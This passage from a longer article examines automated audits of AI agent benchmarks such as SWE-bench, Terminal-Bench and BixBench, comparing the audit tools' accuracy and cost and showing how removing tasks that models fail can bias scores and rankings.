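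COBA's accuracy is harder to judge. The summary of *AgentSuite* describes COBA's results as closely matching those of expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks, which is too vague to compare with the other tools' figures.

### Learning from earlier human labels

An auditor can also learn from past human reviews. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026) introduces ExLabel, which works in two phases. First, a model judges tasks that people have already labelled, compares its verdicts with theirs and writes down a general lesson from each case. It can also add, change or delete lessons. Second, it looks up the most relevant lessons before judging a new task.

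For example, one Django task is to mark a feature as outdated, but the test requires a warning with exact wording that the instruction doesn't give. A model accepted the test when it had no lessons, but flagged it after learning that tests shouldn't demand unstated details.

The researchers tested ExLabel on tasks in eight programming languages, using labels from earlier reviews of SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench. With each of three models, ExLabel had a higher F1 than five other methods. On average, it wrongly flagged 3.3% of clear instructions and 15.1% of adequate tests. At those rates, a benchmark with 450 sound tasks would have about 15 false alarms about instructions and 68 about tests.

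These results probably overstate how well automated audits work. The researchers kept only the tasks on which all the human annotators agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases. Also, the SWE-bench labels come from the 2024 review behind SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI later found 82 faulty tasks that had passed that review. A tool that learns from these labels may accept the same faults, and testing it against the labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

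### The results side by side

In this table, figures in brackets include partial matches:

| Benchmark and audit | Who set the yardstick | Independent? | Recall | Precision | Audit cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's filter | Five engineers per flagged task | Partly, as they could see the analysis | Unknown | 87% | Not given |
| SWE-bench Pro, the repair's two audits | Engineers, then a review of the whole set | No for precision, since engineers checked the flags | At most 67% | 71–78% | Not given |
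| Terminal-Bench 2, Auto Benchmark Audit with runs | Maintainers | Yes | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) | $0.64 without runs |
| 12 benchmarks, Auto Benchmark Audit from files | The paper's reviewers | No, since they checked its findings | Not measured | 73% (91%) | About $0.60 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Auto Benchmark Audit with runs | The paper's reviewers | No, since they checked its findings | Not measured | 92% (96%) | $0.42 without runs |
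| BixBench, BenchGuard with five models | Phylo's experts | Yes, though the company is linked to the tool | 83% (96%) | (29%) | $0.29 |
| BixBench, BenchGuard with its best model | Phylo's experts | Yes, with the same link | 54% (79%) | (32%) | $0.12 |
| ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard with its best model | BenchGuard, confirmed by the benchmark's authors | No | 83% (92%) | (58%) | $0.09 |

The precision figures aren't directly comparable. For Terminal-Bench 2 and ScienceAgentBench, they cover only findings on tasks with known faults. For BixBench, they cover findings on all 50 tasks, and a finding counts as a false alarm if the experts missed the fault. In the two hand-checked samples, reviewers could accept faults that nobody had reported before.

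The audits with available prices all cost less than a dollar per task. At $0.60 per task, auditing all of SWE-bench Pro would cost about $440. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts human annotation at about $100 and just over an hour per task. At that price, annotating the same benchmark would cost about $73,000.

Most of the effort in an automated audit is the time people spend on its flags, such as the 404 hours in the repair of SWE-bench Pro. Running more models is cheap but adds to that work. On BixBench, using all five models instead of the best one cost an extra $8.40 and raised the number of matched problems from 13 to 20 of the 24, but it also raised the number of findings from 66 to 383. Keeping only the problems that at least three models matched would shorten the list, but it would leave 11 problems, fewer than the 13 that the best model matched alone.

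## Does removing tasks that current models fail bias the benchmark?

Audits often start from the tasks that models fail, because few people complain about a pass. If maintainers read only those tasks and remove the ones they judge broken, the benchmark loses impossible tasks and tasks that reject correct solutions, but keeps tasks that accept wrong ones. Scores then rise, partly because the benchmark is fairer and partly because it has become too easy.

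### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 85 sound tasks, 10 impossible ones and 5 with graders so lenient that every agent passes. A model passes 65 of the sound tasks and all 5 lenient ones, for a raw score of 70%. Its true success rate, counting only the sound tasks, is 65/85, or 76.5%.

The maintainers read the model's 30 failures and remove the 10 impossible tasks, along with 5 sound tasks that are so hard they look unfair. The model now scores 70/85, or 82.4%. The audit has turned a score that was 6.5 points too low into one that is 5.9 points too high. Removing only the impossible tasks would have given 70/90, or 77.8%, so most of the excess comes from removing the hard tasks and the rest from the lenient graders.

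A year later, a stronger model passes everything the first one did and 15 more sound tasks, including the five hard ones:

| Version of the benchmark | Tasks | First model | Stronger model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| All 15 broken tasks removed | 85 | 76.5% | 94.1% | 17.6 points |
| After the audit of failures | 85 | 82.4% | 94.1% | 11.8 points |

The audit of failures costs the stronger model a third of its lead, because it gets no credit for the five hard tasks.

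The maintainers can't see this loss during the audit, because removing a task that every current model fails multiplies all the models' scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The loss affects the results only when a later model could have passed the task.

The ranking can change at once if the maintainers read only one model's failures. Suppose a second model also passes 65 sound tasks, but it passes the five hard ones that the first model fails and fails five that the first model passes. The two models are equally good, but after the audit the first scores 82.4% and the second 76.5%.

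### Selecting tasks by model errors

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues against the opposite practice, adversarial filtering, in which benchmark makers keep only the questions that some existing model gets wrong. Humanity's Last Exam was filtered this way. Such a filter can remove whole skills from the test if the filtering model has already mastered them. A new model can also top the leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the filtering model, because the filter has removed the questions that would expose those mistakes.

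Removing tasks because a model fails them favours the model whose failures the maintainers read, and it stops the benchmark from testing skills that model lacks. This matters more as scores rise. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as much test data. A benchmark that discards its hardest valid tasks reaches these high scores sooner.

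It makes sense to remove an impossible task, because it measures nothing, holds every score below 100%, and wastes money on runs that can't succeed. These reasons don't apply to a task that is possible but that nobody has passed yet, and the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The amount of bias from removing tasks therefore depends on how often the auditors confuse them.

### Rescored leaderboards

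Wang and colleagues recalculated two public leaderboards without the tasks that their auditor had flagged after reading recorded runs. These are the score changes, in percentage points, for the top 15 entries on each new leaderboard:

| Benchmark | Without major flags | Without major or minor flags |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +4.1 to +5.3 | +10.7 to +13.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | +3.1 to +9.3 | +5.7 to +14.8 |

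On SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries keep their places whether only tasks with major flags are removed or those with minor flags are removed too. Removing only the tasks with major flags moves most other entries by two places or fewer. Removing both kinds moves one entry up eight places and another down eight. The coding agent Warp, originally 11th, falls to 15th when only tasks with major flags are removed but rises to 4th when both kinds are.

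These changes in rank reflect small differences in score. After the wider removal, the 4th and 15th entries are only 0.8 points apart, which is at most four tasks.

Terminal-Bench 2 changes more. The three entries that use the ForgeCode scaffold gain 5.7 to 7.5 points from the wider removal, while most of the others gain more than ten. One ForgeCode entry drops seven places. The ForgeCode entries must have passed more of the flagged tasks than most other entries did. They may have guessed unstated requirements or benefited from lenient graders, or the tasks may have been sound.

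The same uncertainty applies to the overall gains. An agent's score rises whenever it passed a smaller share of the removed tasks than of the rest, whether those tasks were broken or just hard. Wang and colleagues conclude from the larger gains in the last column that minor flags aren't cosmetic. But a minor flag marks a gap that a competent developer could bridge with some work, so an agent may fail such a task for lack of skill. The gains from removing only the tasks with major flags are better evidence of real faults, though people had confirmed only a sample of those flags.

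### Do the flags merely follow failure?

An auditor that sees failed runs might flag tasks as broken just because the agent failed them. The rescored leaderboards would then be circular, since removing the tasks an agent failed raises its score.

To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks into four groups by whether the agent passed and whether the auditor flagged the task, once for the audit with runs and once for the audit of files alone. On most of the benchmarks, the audit with runs flagged about as many passed tasks as the file audit, or more. They take this as evidence that the extra flags don't just mark tasks the agent failed.

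The test does rule out the crudest version of the problem, in which the auditor flags only failed tasks. A weaker bias could easily get through. In this invented case, an agent passes 70 tasks and fails 30:

| Audit | Failed tasks flagged | Passed tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 5 of 30 | 5 of 70 |
| Files and runs | 15 of 30 | 8 of 70 |

Adding the runs raises the number of flagged passes from five to eight, so this auditor would do well on the test. But 10 of the 13 extra flags are on failed tasks, and the auditor now flags half of all failures.

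Even that wouldn't prove a bias, because false rejections do cause failures. A better check would be for people to review flags from both groups without knowing which runs passed. If the flags on failed tasks were wrong more often, the auditor would be biased toward attributing the agent's failures to broken tasks.

Flags on passed tasks also don't show that the auditor is good at finding false passes, since an agent can pass an overly strict test by luck and the auditor may be flagging the strictness. The auditor's instructions mention tests that accept wrong solutions, but their five descriptions of a task fault all concern correct or reasonable work that would fail. An auditor with these instructions may miss lenient graders even if it reads every passing run.

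### Regrading CORE-Bench

In one case, people read a strong agent's failures on CORE-Bench by hand. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the benchmark's hardest level with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run the agent and noticed grading errors. After the benchmark's team checked these errors, the score rose to 95%.

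Nine tasks had faults, which left two real failures. In eight of the nine, the team read the agent's answers and graded them all as correct. Some of these tasks were ambiguous, and in others the grader's accepted range was too narrow. The team had calculated each range from the variation across three runs of the paper's code. If all three results were identical, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. The ninth task required a dataset that was no longer online, so the team removed it.

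This is good evidence that failures are worth reading. Kapoor adds that many such errors appear only with capable agents. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few of them got far enough to solve a task correctly in an unexpected way. The team also corrected grades where it could instead of removing tasks, so the benchmark lost only one task.

The correction was one-sided, though. Kapoor doesn't mention a similar check of the agent's passes, and some CORE-Bench answers are easy to guess or to find without running the code. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also gives a manually validated score for only this entry and automated grades alone for the other 48. The second-placed entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same scaffold, has 62%, which is 16 points behind the leader's automated score and 33 points behind its corrected score. Some of Sonnet 4.5's failures may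 be false rejections too.

### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of passes as well as the failures. In the example of 100 tasks, reading 20 of the model's 70 passes gives an 82% chance of finding at least one of the five false passes. The sample won't identify all the lenient graders, but it gives an estimate of how many passes are false.

According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

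At those rates, a model that truly solves half the tasks would score about 42%. Correcting only the false rejections would raise this to 54%, so auditing failures alone on this benchmark would make the score too high, but closer to the true 50% than before. The rates are uncertain because a model did the judging and Datacurve sells a rival product. Datacurve reports that the tests in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, accept only 0.3% of wrong patches, but *Veritas* found that about a third of DeepSWE's graders gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece missing.

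#### Repairing instead of removing

If auditors repair a hard task instead of removing it, the task stays in the benchmark even if they were wrong to think it was broken. An unnecessary clarification may make the task a little easier, but the benchmark can still show whether a stronger model passes it.

Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to produce version 2.1. Agents have now solved every task, including several that none had solved before, so removing those would have discarded usable tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points. This gain is more convincing than a similar one from removing tasks because the agent had to complete the repaired tasks, although some of them also gave it more time or memory.

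*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, so the order stayed much the same. The correlation would be about that high if 12 of the agents each moved two places and the rest stayed put.

Repairing known faults doesn't fix false passes that nobody has looked for. A November version of *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) credits a new audit with finding half of the 28 faulty tasks, and earlier audits and public reports with finding the other half. People who report problems have usually lost points because of them, so their reports are less likely to reveal false passes.

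Repairs can also make old results unusable. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by how much work a change causes. According to its version 4.0 announcement, a new instruction or environment requires running the agents again, while a new grader only requires regrading saved work. Fixing an overly strict grader therefore takes much less effort than rewriting an instruction.

#### Deciding the rules first

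Warp's two new ranks show why maintainers should decide which flags count before they see any scores. Someone who had seen both leaderboards could choose the one they preferred and justify it afterwards.

A rule for removing tasks should also not depend on any one model's results. Terminal-Bench 4.0 drops a task as too easy only if every latest-generation model from every developer passes it five times out of five. Removing tasks that models pass lowers scores, but this rule lowers them for all those models alike. Only two tasks met the rule.

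Without fixed rules, even an audit that looks for faults in both directions can change the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised set of tasks for estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also added 73. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria.

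#### Publishing both scores

METR published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers can see how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend doing the same for audited benchmarks. The difference can be large. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that one model's time horizon was 11.3 hours under one scoring rule and more than 270 hours under another.

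Medical testing offers a stricter precedent. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* compared a new test for joint infections with an established method. When the two disagreed and enough of the sample was left, the researchers ran further tests. They reported the results but did not use them to recalculate the new test's accuracy. Rechecking only the disagreements could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it, because it could turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse. The same is true of a model's score when people recheck only its failures. The original score should therefore remain the main one until someone has checked the passes too.

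#### Using auditors from other developers

An auditor that shares an agent's blind spot may attribute the agent's mistake to the task, which removes a sound task from the benchmark. An auditor from another developer is somewhat less likely to share the blind spot.

The rescored leaderboards allow a rough check for favouritism, because the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7 and many of the entries use Claude models. After removing tasks with either kind of flag, the six top entries on SWE-bench Verified that name only Claude models gain an average of 11.7 points, and the four that name only other developers' models gain about the same. On Terminal-Bench 2, the average gains are 10.7 points for Claude entries and 10.8 for the others. These results show no sign that the auditor favoured Claude models, at least among the top 15 entries.

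That comparison can't detect a mistake that models from all developers make, because every entry would then gain equally. Changing the auditor won't help either. Before removing a task that every agent fails, maintainers could ask a person who hasn't seen the agents' answers to solve it.
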